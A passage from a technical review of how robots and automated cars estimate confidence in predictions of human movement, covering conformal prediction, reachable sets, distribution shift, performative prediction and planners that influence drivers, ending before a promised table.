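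### Learning from corrections to a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues also applied model confidence to physical corrections, where a person pushes a robot's arm while it is moving. Suppose the software tracks the cup's height above the table but not its tilt. If someone turns the cup upright, the push also changes its height a little. Ordinary learning software would treat the push as a correction to height and change the wrong part of its plan.

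To detect such pushes, the software compares the person's push *u* with the gentlest push *u*\* that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Its estimate of confidence is

β̂ = *k* / (2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)),

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much effort is assumed to matter to people. If the gentlest push takes 1 unit of squared effort, a push that takes 1.1 units gives ten times the confidence of one that takes 2. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes more or less straight down, while someone who is turning it spends effort that a change in height doesn't explain.

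The software then converts β̂ into a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and updates its estimate θ of what the person wants:

θₙₑₓₜ = θ − α*w*(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned).

Here Φ lists the known features of a path, such as its total distance from the table, and α sets how fast the software learns. At *w* = 1 it learns from the push as usual, and at *w* = 0 it learns nothing.

Twelve more participants tested this on four household tasks. In two of the tasks, the software represented the feature they were correcting, and in the other two it did not. When the feature was missing, the arm ended up significantly closer to the desired behavior with estimated confidence than with a fixed β (*p* = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the feature was represented. Participants also reported less unintended learning with estimated confidence, although they did not rate the arm significantly better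 at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

This success depended on calibration with pushes collected earlier from another 12 people. The researchers knew what these people had been instructed to do, so they could learn what values of β̂ to expect for explained and unexplained pushes. No one can label the reasons for pedestrians' movements as reliably. And when confidence is low, the arm can ignore the push and carry on, but a vehicle can't ignore a pedestrian just because its model can't explain her movements.

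### Widening a neural network's forecast

A neural network that predicts movement often has no *Q* and no list of goals, but it may report its own uncertainty, which software can then scale. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, did this with Trajectron++, a network that predicts a driver's acceleration and steering as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. They replaced the covariance with

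Σ / β,

where β runs from 0.03 to 1. At 1, the network's forecast stays as it was. At 0.03, its standard deviations are 5.8 times as large. After each observed action, a Bayesian update shifts probability between the two ends of the range, and the software uses the weighted average as β. It then computes a reachable set from the widened forecast, a technique that the next section takes up.

The method was tested in simulation on two scenes from a public driving dataset, with an automated car approaching an intersection at 21 meters per second (76 km/h). In one scene, a driver started a U-turn from the rightmost lane, and in the other, a driver ran a stop sign.

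| Scene | Distance to stop line at warning, with confidence | Without confidence |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

In both scenes, the confidence estimate gave about two seconds' more warning. The car then braked moderately, at 4.2 and 4.6 m/s², and stopped before the intersection. Without the estimate, it braked at 10 m/s² and still crashed. In the stop-sign scene, because the surrounding cars were waiting, the network had predicted that the driver would wait too, but the confidence estimate fell as soon as the driver moved.

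Two scenes are enough to show that the idea can work, but too few to show how often it would. Nakamura and Bansal picked these scenes because the network was likely to predict them badly, and they tuned the lower limit of 0.03 by hand until the car was safe in both. They did not count how often the same setting would make the car brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. The comparison also started from a narrow forecast, because the reachable set used only the middle 7.5 percent of the probability distribution over predicted actions. A wider band might have given an earlier warning without any confidence estimate, but it would also have made the car more cautious everywhere.

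### Faster forecasts for several people

Tests of the 2018 method had involved no more than two people, and robots using it had to move slowly because the predictions took so long to compute. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, largely removed this obstacle with software that simulates 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. For each future, the software samples a value of β and a goal according to their current probabilities, and then a series of steps. Forecasting one person's movement takes about 8 milliseconds.

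In a test with a wheeled robot in a 9.6-by-5.4-meter room, the software still updated its forecasts 11 times a second with five people present, and the robot averaged 0.7 meters per second. With a faster planner, the robot reached 1.1 meters per second.

The faster computation did not solve the freezing robot problem. Around several people, the forecasts covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore assigned a very low probability to fast movements by anyone the camera detected as stationary. This freed up space in the room, but it would be dangerous to assume the same about a woman standing at a curb.

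The robot also had near misses, which the researchers attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behavior. Confidence estimation is meant to guard against such mismatches, but it evidently did not catch them all in time. The planner penalized a path only when the chance of a collision reached 10 percent, ten times the limit used for the quadcopter. People also often adjusted their movements to the robot's, and the human model did not account for this.

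### Monitoring a predictor while it runs

A neural network that predicts how road users will move can fail while its forecasts still look plausible and its uncertainty estimate does not rise. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, call such failures silent. They therefore monitor the prediction errors, comparing each forecast with what road users then did.

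A single large error means little, because errors rise and fall in normal traffic. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, had found that errors tend to switch between a low and a high level as the driving situation changes. They therefore adjusted the alarm threshold to the current level. The 2026 monitor looks at pairs of successive errors, so that it can also detect a change in how the errors switch. For each block *k* of recent errors, it measures the difference *D*ₖ from normal driving and updates a running total:

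*W*ₖ = max(0, *W*ₖ₋₁ + *D*ₖ − ζ).

The allowance ζ keeps the total *W* near zero in normal driving, and the alarm sounds when *W* exceeds a threshold. If each block exceeds the allowance by 0.2, a threshold of 0.9 sets off the alarm after five blocks and a threshold of 1.8 after ten. Raising the threshold delays the alarm roughly in proportion, while the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially.

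Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well a monitor separates unfamiliar cases from normal ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 2026 monitor's AUROC was 0.93 on highways, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in dense, unstructured traffic in Beijing, better than every method it was compared with. But when Guo and Su set it to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar cases in Beijing, it raised false alarms in 39 percent of the normal ones. Areas with many pedestrians were among the hardest, because the two levels of error were close together there and errors varied widely within each level.

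The tests used artificial changes. Guo and Su shifted recorded paths by half a meter on average, which more than doubled the prediction error. Real changes in behavior could be easier or harder to detect. In one comparison, the alarm came about 17.5 time steps after the change, compared with 26.9 for the next-best method. At ten measurements a second, 17.5 steps would take 1.75 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 24 meters in that time. Using the average error over a whole forecast adds a further delay, because a three-second forecast can't be fully scored until three seconds after it is made. This kind of monitor is therefore much better suited to detecting a lasting change, such as snow or a city where people have different habits, than one pedestrian's sudden step.

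In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) detect unfamiliar situations without waiting to see what happens next. Their software splits the movement it has already observed into two halves and predicts the second from the first. It then calculates how strongly training on the result would change the network's internal values, and treats a large change as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. On driving data from new cities and new weather, this gave an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method. When they removed right turns, left turns or high speeds from another network's training data, the AUROC for detecting them was between 0.70 and 0.79. These are clear improvements, but at 0.71 the monitor still rates a normal case as more unfamiliar than a truly unfamiliar one in 29 percent of pairs.

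De Vita and colleagues also tried using the prediction error for the second half directly. In the new cities and weather, this gave an AUROC of 0.51, hardly better than guessing. People in an unfamiliar city may well have moved predictably over those few seconds. A good recent fit is therefore weak evidence that a network is operating in familiar conditions, and its forecasts are not always bad when conditions are new.

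Not all bad forecasts matter, either. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, give the example of a network that wrongly predicts parked cars will turn, which doesn't matter if the robot would have driven the same way anyway. But when the network wrongly predicts that a stopped truck will move off, the robot hits something. They rank errors by regret, which is the same idea as the difference *L*(*a*) − *L*(*a*\*) defined earlier. To make regret comparable across situations, they consider what probability the robot's planner would have given each action if it had known what people would do, and measure how much higher that probability is for the best action than for the one the robot took.

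Regret can't serve as a warning, because calculating it requires knowing what people did next, but it can help engineers decide which data to use for retraining. In a test with simulated traffic, retraining the predictor on the 23 percent of the data with the highest regret worked about as well as retraining it on all of the data.

Other systems adjust the forecast continuously and need no alarm. The software in *CoCoNav* (2026), tested on a four-legged robot among pedestrians, uses a form of conformal prediction to adjust the error bounds around its forecasts as recent errors grow or shrink.

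## What safety guarantees survive when people differ from the data?

A robot that monitors its forecasts can detect a mistake only after a person does something its model did not predict. Other methods try to guarantee safety in advance, but each guarantee depends on an assumption about people, such as that no one can move faster than a certain speed or that new pedestrians resemble the recorded ones.

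### Worst-case reachable sets

If a person can't move faster than 2 meters per second, then after 3 seconds she must be within 6 meters of where she started. Her reachable set is a disk of 113 square meters. An agent that stays out of this disk, and out of the smaller disks for every earlier moment, can't hit her, whatever she intends to do. The guarantee doesn't depend on a list of destinations or data on where people usually walk, so it holds equally for someone who is distracted or has unusual habits.

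Conventional reachable sets block a lot of space. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* describes a crosswalk where such a set for one pedestrian keeps two approaching vehicles from proceeding. The paper proposes using recorded paths to shrink the set, but this makes the safety guarantee depend on data again.

Replanning lets a vehicle drive less cautiously, because it only has to keep open the option of stopping. A car travelling at *v* meters per second and braking at 7 m/s² needs *v*²/14 meters to stop. Its last chance to stop comes *v*/14 seconds before it would otherwise reach the pedestrian. In that time, a pedestrian moving at 2 meters per second covers *v*/7 meters. At 50 km/h this is about 2 meters, so the car can keep its speed if she stands farther than that from its path. If she stands 1 meter away, it has to slow to 25 km/h. These figures ignore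 any delay in braking and the time the car takes to get past her.

The guarantee fails if a person moves faster than the assumed speed limit. The average runner in the Glasgow experiment would cover 2.6 meters in the last second before the car arrives, so a 2-meter margin would not protect her. A limit of 3 meters per second would cover her, but it would enlarge the 3-second disk to 254 square meters, and some people run even faster. The guarantee also doesn't cover people the agent has not detected.

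### Reachable sets that include the agent's belief

Bansal and colleagues sought a method between planning for the worst case and relying on exact probabilities. In their example, a pedestrian walks between the model's two destinations, and the software assigns a probability *p* to her going to the left one. An ordinary Bayesian predictor uses *p* to calculate the likelihood of each future position. Their method instead computes a reachable set over her position and *p* together.

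The software starts from her current position and the current *p*. It discards every walking direction whose probability density is below a threshold δ and treats the rest as equally possible. For each remaining direction, it computes where she would be and what *p* would become once the robot had observed that movement. It then repeats the process from each new position, using the new *p* to calculate which directions meet the threshold. The forecast contains every position she could reach this way, whatever value *p* has by then. The software does this in continuous time by solving an equation from optimal control.

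With the angles used earlier (destinations 30 degrees to either side and a standard deviation of 45 degrees), the density for walking straight ahead is 0.41 per radian under either destination, and so for any value of *p*. With a threshold of 0.2, the set includes the path straight ahead even if the software assigns a probability of 1 to her going left. An ordinary predictor can miss that path because it multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, which makes a long run of steps straight ahead unlikely even though each one is fairly likely.

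The guarantee requires that any action likely enough under the person's true behavior is also likely enough under the robot's current belief. This is much easier to satisfy than a requirement that the model be correct, but the guarantee doesn't cover surprising actions. Turning around, for example, has a density of about 0.002, so she would leave the set if she did it. Bansal and colleagues also warn that too high a threshold makes the set overly optimistic. At a threshold of 0.45, software that assigned a probability of 1 to her going left would discard the path straight ahead.

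In their simulation, the robot using the ordinary predictor collided with the person, while the robot using the new method passed safely. The full worst-case set would also have been safe, but it was much larger. They then demonstrated the scenario with a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) and a human participant tracked by motion capture. They describe the outcome as confirming the simulation, but do not report the number of trials or any distances. The comparison shows that a wrong list of destinations can cause a collision and that their method can prevent it, but not how often either would happen.

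Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long a robot might have to watch someone before relying on its model of her. In their example, the software starts with a 10 percent probability that a person is walking straight ahead and a 90 percent probability that she is moving at random. If she is walking straight, the software takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to raise the first probability to 90 percent. It takes longest when she keeps to a heading 15 degrees off. A robot could guard against both possibilities for the full 11.2 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels 156 meters in that time, so most encounters would end before the robot could stop taking that precaution.

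### How conformal prediction sets a safety radius

Conformal prediction needs no limit on what people can do. It uses a predictor's past errors to draw a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. With 99 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 10 percent, it works as follows:

1. Engineers train a predictor on one set of recordings and keep other recordings for calibration.
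2. For each of 99 calibration cases, they measure the distance between where the predictor placed the person and where she actually was, say, two seconds later.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. They take the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where *n* is the number of errors and δ the allowed failure rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the safety radius is the 90th smallest error.

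If that error is 0.8 meters, the agent stays at least 0.8 meters from each new forecast position.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) explain why this works in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So the probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error is 90 in 100, or slightly more if there are ties. This holds however good or bad the predictor is, although a poor predictor gets a larger circle.

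Guaranteeing a low failure rate requires a lot of data. The earlier braking threshold was about one in a thousand. With δ at 0.001 and 99 errors, the radius given by the formula is the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so no finite radius is large enough. The engineers would need at least 999 errors, and with exactly 999 the radius would be the largest error they had measured.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner around such regions. They allowed a failure rate of 0.25 percent at each of 20 time steps to keep the total at 5 percent, which meant using the 1,996th smallest of 2,000 errors. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test cases stayed inside all their regions, although the guarantee required only 475. The method is cautious because it adds the failure rates as if failures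 at different steps never happened in the same case.

They also simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car broke its safety constraint in one of 100 runs, and the guarantee allowed five. But the proof requires the planner to find an acceptable path at every step, and they let this planner relax the collision constraint to keep it running, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those runs. The same simulator produced the calibration and test pedestrians, so the two groups matched by design.

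### What the 90 percent covers

Exchangeability means that the old and new cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable, but successive errors for the same pedestrian usually aren't, because one large error tends to follow another.

Even with exchangeable cases, the 90 percent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Feldman and colleagues point out that coverage varies from set to set according to a beta distribution. With 99 errors in the calibration set, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so a particular robot's true coverage could easily be 86 or 94 percent. With 999 errors, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

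The guarantee is also an average over people and places, so it can hold even if the misses are concentrated among people who step into the road. Suppose 5 in 100 pedestrians turn sharply and the circle misses all of them. If it contains 94.7 percent of the others, overall coverage is still 90 percent. A radius that covers 95 percent of people at four quiet crossings and 70 percent outside a school also averages 90 percent if all five places are equally busy.

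### How distribution shift breaks the guarantee

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied conformal prediction to a constant-velocity model of traffic, with a target of 90 percent coverage. When the calibration data contained only vehicles driving straight, the prediction regions covered just 66.9 percent of turning vehicles. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made hardly any difference, with 90th-percentile errors of 23.9 and 23.7 meters. Coverage depends on whether the prediction errors change, and they can change more with a new maneuver than with a new location.

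Local calibration can restore the coverage even if the predictor was trained elsewhere. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) trained pedestrian predictors on four scenes and calibrated them on half of the test recordings from a fifth. Coverage on the other half averaged 90.9 percent, and was 90.3 percent in the Hotel scene, where a basic network had failed badly in the experiment by Schöller and colleagues. Because the calibration and test data came from the same scene, the result mainly shows the value of collecting data where the robot will work, although the paper presents it as robustness to distribution shift.

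Shift can also make the regions too large, which leads to needless caution. In the same paper, regions calibrated on slow traffic covered 99.8 percent of fast vehicles, which tend to drive straighter.

Correia and Louizos (2025) show in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that a shift can reduce coverage by at most the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. When errors fall into a few bands, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each band. The table gives a made-up example with a safety radius of 0.8 meters.

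| Prediction error | Calibration data | Crossing with many runners | Quiet path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 m | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.3 to 0.8 m | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Over 0.8 m | 10% | 23% | 0% |

At the crossing, the distance from the calibration data is (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.13)/2 = 0.13, so coverage can't fall below 77 percent. The actual coverage is exactly 77 percent. On the quiet path, the distance is 0.40, so the bound guarantees only 50 percent, although the radius covers everyone. The distance measures how much the errors have changed, whether for better or worse.

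*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives bounds that are generally tighter than those based on total variation distance. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the shares of old and new errors that fall below any given size. If one team rounded its errors to even centimeters and another to odd ones, the two sets would share no values. The total variation distance would then be 1, making its bound useless, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance could be close to zero.

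To apply either bound, engineers have to know the distance, which usually requires errors from the new setting. Correia and Louizos found a way to estimate the lost coverage without knowing the outcomes there, but their method has to score every possible answer. An image classifier can do this because it chooses from a short list of labels, but a pedestrian's possible future positions are too numerous to list. However, a robot can see where each person went a few seconds later, so it can collect new errors as it works.

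Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use this kind of data by giving recent errors more weight. If each error counts 1 percent less than the one after it, an error from 100 cases ago has about 37 percent of the latest error's weight. On records of Australian electricity use, standard conformal prediction fell far below its 90 percent coverage target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The weights must be fixed in advance, and they help only if recent cases resemble the next one more closely than older ones do.

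### Adjusting the radius after each miss

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, change the radius whenever a new error comes in. Their software replaces the fixed failure rate δ with a working value δₜ, and updates it by

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − *e*ₜ),

where *e*ₜ is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its region and 0 if it fell inside. The learning rate γ sets how fast the radius changes.

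With δ at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. Suppose δₜ starts at 0.1 and the list still holds the same 99 errors. One miss moves the radius from the 90th smallest error to the 95th, and a second moves it to the 99th. After a third, δₜ is negative and the region has no limit. In practice, Dixit and colleagues cap the radius at the largest error physically possible in one time step, so the agent then falls back on a worst-case assumption about how fast things can move.

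The guarantee is an average over time. After *T* steps, average coverage is at least

1 − δ − (δ₀ + γ)/(*T*γ),

where δ₀ is the starting value of δₜ. With these numbers, that is 0.9 − 3/*T*. Over 300 steps it comes to 89 percent, but over the 12 steps of a standard 4.8-second pedestrian forecast it is only 65 percent.

The average also doesn't limit when the misses happen. While a woman stands still at the curb, every forecast is a hit, and each hit shrinks the radius a little. After 20 hits, the radius has shrunk to the 80th smallest error. If she then steps out, the first few forecasts may all miss before the region grows enough to include her. Three misses at intervals of 0.4 seconds take 1.2 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 17 meters in that time.

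The guarantee also covers only forecasts one step ahead, because the software can't score a longer forecast until later, and it holds only if the planner finds an acceptable path every time. Dixit and colleagues tested this in simulations of a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each setting. With the failure rate set to 2.5 percent, the planner always had a path in only 83.8 percent of runs, compared with 97.1 percent for a method based on a Kalman filter. In those runs, it avoided the frisbee 99.2 percent of the time and was less cautious than the other methods, passing much closer to the frisbee. Dixit and colleagues attribute the planning failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions and suggest adding a backup controller. The test is weak evidence about pedestrians, because a frisbee follows the laws of flight and has no intentions.

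Later work on crowds had similar problems. In a test under distribution shift, *CoCoNav* found that the bounds from adaptive conformal prediction repeatedly became infinite, which leaves a robot nowhere to go. CoCoNav's own method keeps the bounds finite, and the robot reached its goal in every trial, taking 28.8 seconds on average. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) clips its regions to keep them usable for navigation. The paper acknowledges that clipping removes the formal guarantee and that coverage can temporarily fall below the target in unfamiliar conditions.

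### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

Robust conformal prediction enlarges the radius in advance to cover every new error distribution within a distance *r* of the old one. In the example with 99 errors and a 10 percent failure rate, allowing for a total variation distance of 0.05 moves the radius from the 90th smallest error to the 95th. If *r* is 0.1 or more, no finite radius is enough, because a tenth of the new pedestrians could be anywhere. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, *r* would have to be below 0.001. An engineer couldn't confirm from a few hundred observations that the shift was that small.

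Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to make *r* small by producing calibration data that match the current conditions. They assume that people's behavior varies with a "nuisance parameter" that the agent can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to produce realistic prediction errors for any value of this parameter. The agent then measures the parameter, generates several hundred synthetic errors and calculates a conformal radius from them. It adds a margin for the remaining difference between synthetic and real errors.

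They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles that followed the ORCA avoidance rule. In ten altered environments, the obstacles moved slightly faster than in the original data, and their goals shifted a little further sideways from one environment to the next. The observable parameter was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The diffusion model learned from five of the environments, and the other five were new to it.

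With the original calibration data and a target of 90 percent, a vehicle that planned its whole route at the start often violated its safety limit. Synthetic errors without a margin also led to some violations. Replanning at every step reduced collisions, even where the regions no longer covered the obstacles as often as they should. With synthetic errors and a margin, the vehicle was almost perfectly safe and the regions met the 90 percent target in all ten environments. The comparison suggests that realistic synthetic data are not enough without a margin for their inaccuracy.

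This guarantee applies to each whole run, so it is stronger than a guarantee about the long-run average, but it holds only if *r* is large enough. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that *r* can't be known without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions, or calculate a limit from the diffusion model's errors on held-out data. For conditions with no data, they use the value from the most similar known conditions. That is reasonable here because four of the five new environments lay between two that the model had learned from, and the fifth was next to one. It would be much riskier for a kind of behavior that nobody had recorded.

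In the experiments, *r* limited how far any error could grow, so the margin was a distance added to the radius. This suits a population that walks a little faster or drifts a little farther sideways, but not one in which a few people do something completely different, because a single much larger error would exceed the assumed limit.

Speed is another obstacle to using the method on the road. Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without synthetic data, and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 meters in half a second. The tests also involved no real people, and each run had a single fixed shift. Rahaman and colleagues leave continually changing conditions for future work, along with shifts that the vehicle itself causes when others respond to its movements.

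## What changes when people react to the agent's own movements?

Data on how people walk past a car depend partly on how that car drove. Suppose a cautious car keeps 2 meters away from every position its software predicts for a pedestrian. Engineers find that 90 percent of people stay within 0.8 meters of their predicted positions, so they cut the distance to 0.8 meters. The car now drives closer and faster. Some people who would have kept walking past the cautious car now stop, hurry or step back, and the new distance may be too small for them. More data from the cautious car would not help, because they would only measure people's reactions to that car more precisely.

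When people react to the agent's movements, the agent itself causes a distribution shift, known as policy-induced shift. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The plan depends on the forecast and its expected error, but people's behavior depends on the plan, so each new plan makes the old error data out of date. The shift also breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction relies on. In the gymnasium experiments described earlier, people gave up their lead much more often to a robot that ignored them than to one that adapted, which suggests that the effect can be large.

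### Fitting the behavior a model causes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* when acting on them changes the outcome. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of outcomes when an agent acts on a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss on a single outcome *Z*. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the outcomes it helps to produce:

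PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it fits the data generated by its own deployment at least as well as any other model would, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast may not have the lowest error. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 when the forecast is 0.5, and any increase in the forecast raises the true probability by a fifth as much. A forecast of 0.7 raises the true probability to 0.74. Retraining moves the forecast to 0.74, which raises the probability to 0.748, and so on until both settle at 0.75. That forecast is stable and matches the true probability. Yet a forecast of 0.83 has a lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188), although the coin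 then lands heads with probability of only 0.77. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

For a car at a crosswalk, the difference can matter much more. Suppose that 98 of 100 people at the curb wait when the car keeps going, and 95 of 100 cross when it slows down. A model that predicts waiting makes the car keep going and is right 98 percent of the time. A model that predicts crossing makes the car yield and is right 95 percent of the time. Both models are stable, and the one that predicts waiting is more accurate. But with that model, 2 in 100 people step in front of a car that isn't yielding. If the car hits one in ten of them, there are 2 collisions per 1,000 encounters. If a collision counts as 1,000 needless stops, the expected loss from collisions equals 2 needless stops per encounter, while the loss from yielding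 is at most 1.

Even a car using a performatively optimal model would keep driving here if the loss measured only prediction error. The optimum is the better outcome for people only if the loss includes injuries and delay. The journalist who waited for Waymo cars at a San Francisco crosswalk may have been in a similar loop.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the distribution of outcomes. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. The crosswalk case violates the second condition, because a slightly different forecast can tip the car from driving on to yielding, which changes what nearly everyone does. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable models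 converge to the one with the highest performative risk. Checking forecasts against outcomes may not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from what happens.

### How pedestrians adjust in front of an automated car

To predict policy-induced shift, engineers need to know how people respond to an approaching car from moment to moment. Al-Haideri and Farooq (*Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, 2026) looked for such responses in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. They selected 137 adults who crossed completely in front of an automated vehicle, away from traffic signals, and divided their walks into 1,875 one-second steps.

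For each step, their model predicted whether the person would speed up or slow down. It combined a standard choice model, which gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities, with a small neural network for patterns that the linear formula misses. One of the inputs was a measure of collision risk:

risk = directional intensity / (1 + closing time).

The intensity is 1 when the car is straight ahead of the walker and falls toward zero as the car moves to her side. A car straight ahead with a closing time of 1 second scores 0.5, and one with a closing time of 4 seconds scores 0.2. A matching measure covers cars behind her.

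People tended to speed up when the risk in front was high and to slow down when the risk was behind them. They were also more likely to speed up when the car seemed to grow quickly in their field of view. But they tended to slow down if the risk in front had been high three seconds earlier, which Al-Haideri and Farooq suggest may be because longer exposure makes people more careful.

The difference between front and rear may arise because pedestrians hurry while they are in danger and relax once they are clear. When someone crosses at right angles to the traffic, the car is ahead of her until she passes its line of travel, and behind her afterwards. If this is right, a car that approaches faster can make her speed up, and a constant-velocity forecast will place her too far back.

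The evidence for this is weak. The model was right in 58 percent of the 563 steps held back for testing, while always guessing "slow down" would have been right in 52 percent. The labels are also rough. A step counted as speeding up if the person covered at least 99 percent of the distance her current speed implied, so someone walking at a steady pace would count as speeding up. Al-Haideri and Farooq report very small standard errors, but these are hard to believe because the steps come from only 137 people and successive steps by the same person are related.

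The sample excluded everyone who waited or turned back, and the one-second steps may have smoothed over fast reactions. The model also left out other traffic, road layout, weather and whether people crossed in groups. The study had no comparison with ordinary cars, so it can't show whether people were reacting to automation. It also can't separate cause from effect, because a car may slow down in response to a person who hurries. An experiment that varied the car's approach would be better evidence of the effects of a new driving policy.

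### Planning to influence people

An agent can also use people's reactions as part of its plan. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that cars which only try to stay out of other drivers' way end up defensive and hard to read. Their software looks for the car's own actions *u*_R that maximize

*R*_R(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H\*(*x*, *u*_R)),

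where *x* is the current situation, *R*_R is the car's reward and *u*_H\* is the driver's predicted response. The human model assumes that the driver chooses the best response according to a reward function, which the software learns from recorded driving.

Because the driver's response depends on *u*_R, the planner finds ways to change what the driver does. The car merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes to get her to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. Nobody programmed these maneuvers individually. A user study suggested that the car could bring about the changes it planned.

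A merge that depends on another driver braking can fail if she doesn't react. According to Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while their car merges ahead because its model predicts that she will brake. Suppose she is driving at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), and the automated car pulls in 15 meters ahead of her at 15 meters per second. The gap closes at 5 meters per second. If she starts braking at 3 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, the cars reach the same speed 3.3 meters apart. If she is looking at her phone and doesn't brake, she hits the automated car after 3 seconds.

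The automated car could avoid a collision by accelerating at 3 m/s², but it would have to start within about 2.2 seconds of merging. She was expected to start braking about 1.5 seconds after the merge, so the software has only 0.7 seconds to detect that she isn't braking and act. If there is slower traffic ahead, the car can't accelerate. If it had merged behind her instead, it would not have depended on her attention.

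People may also respond in the opposite way. A car might keep its speed near a pedestrian because its model predicts that she will wait, but she may speed up to get across first, as two runners in the Glasgow experiment did. Al-Haideri and Farooq likewise found an association between risk in front and speeding up.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports that as cars get better at this kind of planning, they go from too conservative to too aggressive. It proposes adding a penalty for any inconvenience the car causes another driver, and finds that courteous cars leave more space when they merge. In the example above, 5 more meters would give the software an extra second to detect that the driver isn't braking. But if the car uses the same wrong human model to estimate how much the merge inconveniences her, the penalty may be too small.

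A car can also test its model of a driver before relying on it. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car probed a driver's style or attention, for instance by inching forward at an intersection to see whether she would let it through. Probing worked significantly better than passive observation. A small movement does little harm if the driver doesn't respond as expected, provided the car can still stop.

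### Lowering trust in the response model

Tian and colleagues added a safety monitor that takes over from the planner when a collision could become unavoidable. The monitor computes an unsafe set, which contains every combination of positions and speeds from which the other driver could cause a collision within 2 seconds no matter what the robot car did. If the monitor guards against everything the driver could physically do, this set is large and the monitor often overrides the planner.

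To shrink the set, their software assumes that the driver is either a follower, who makes room for the robot car, or a leader, who expects the robot car to make room. It ignores any maneuver of hers with a probability below 0.001 under this model. It also estimates her role and the model confidence β from her recent driving. If neither role explains what she does, confidence falls and the unsafe set grows back toward its full size.

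Tian and colleagues simulated 20 interactions for each type of driver in two settings. The table shows how often the monitor overrode the planner.

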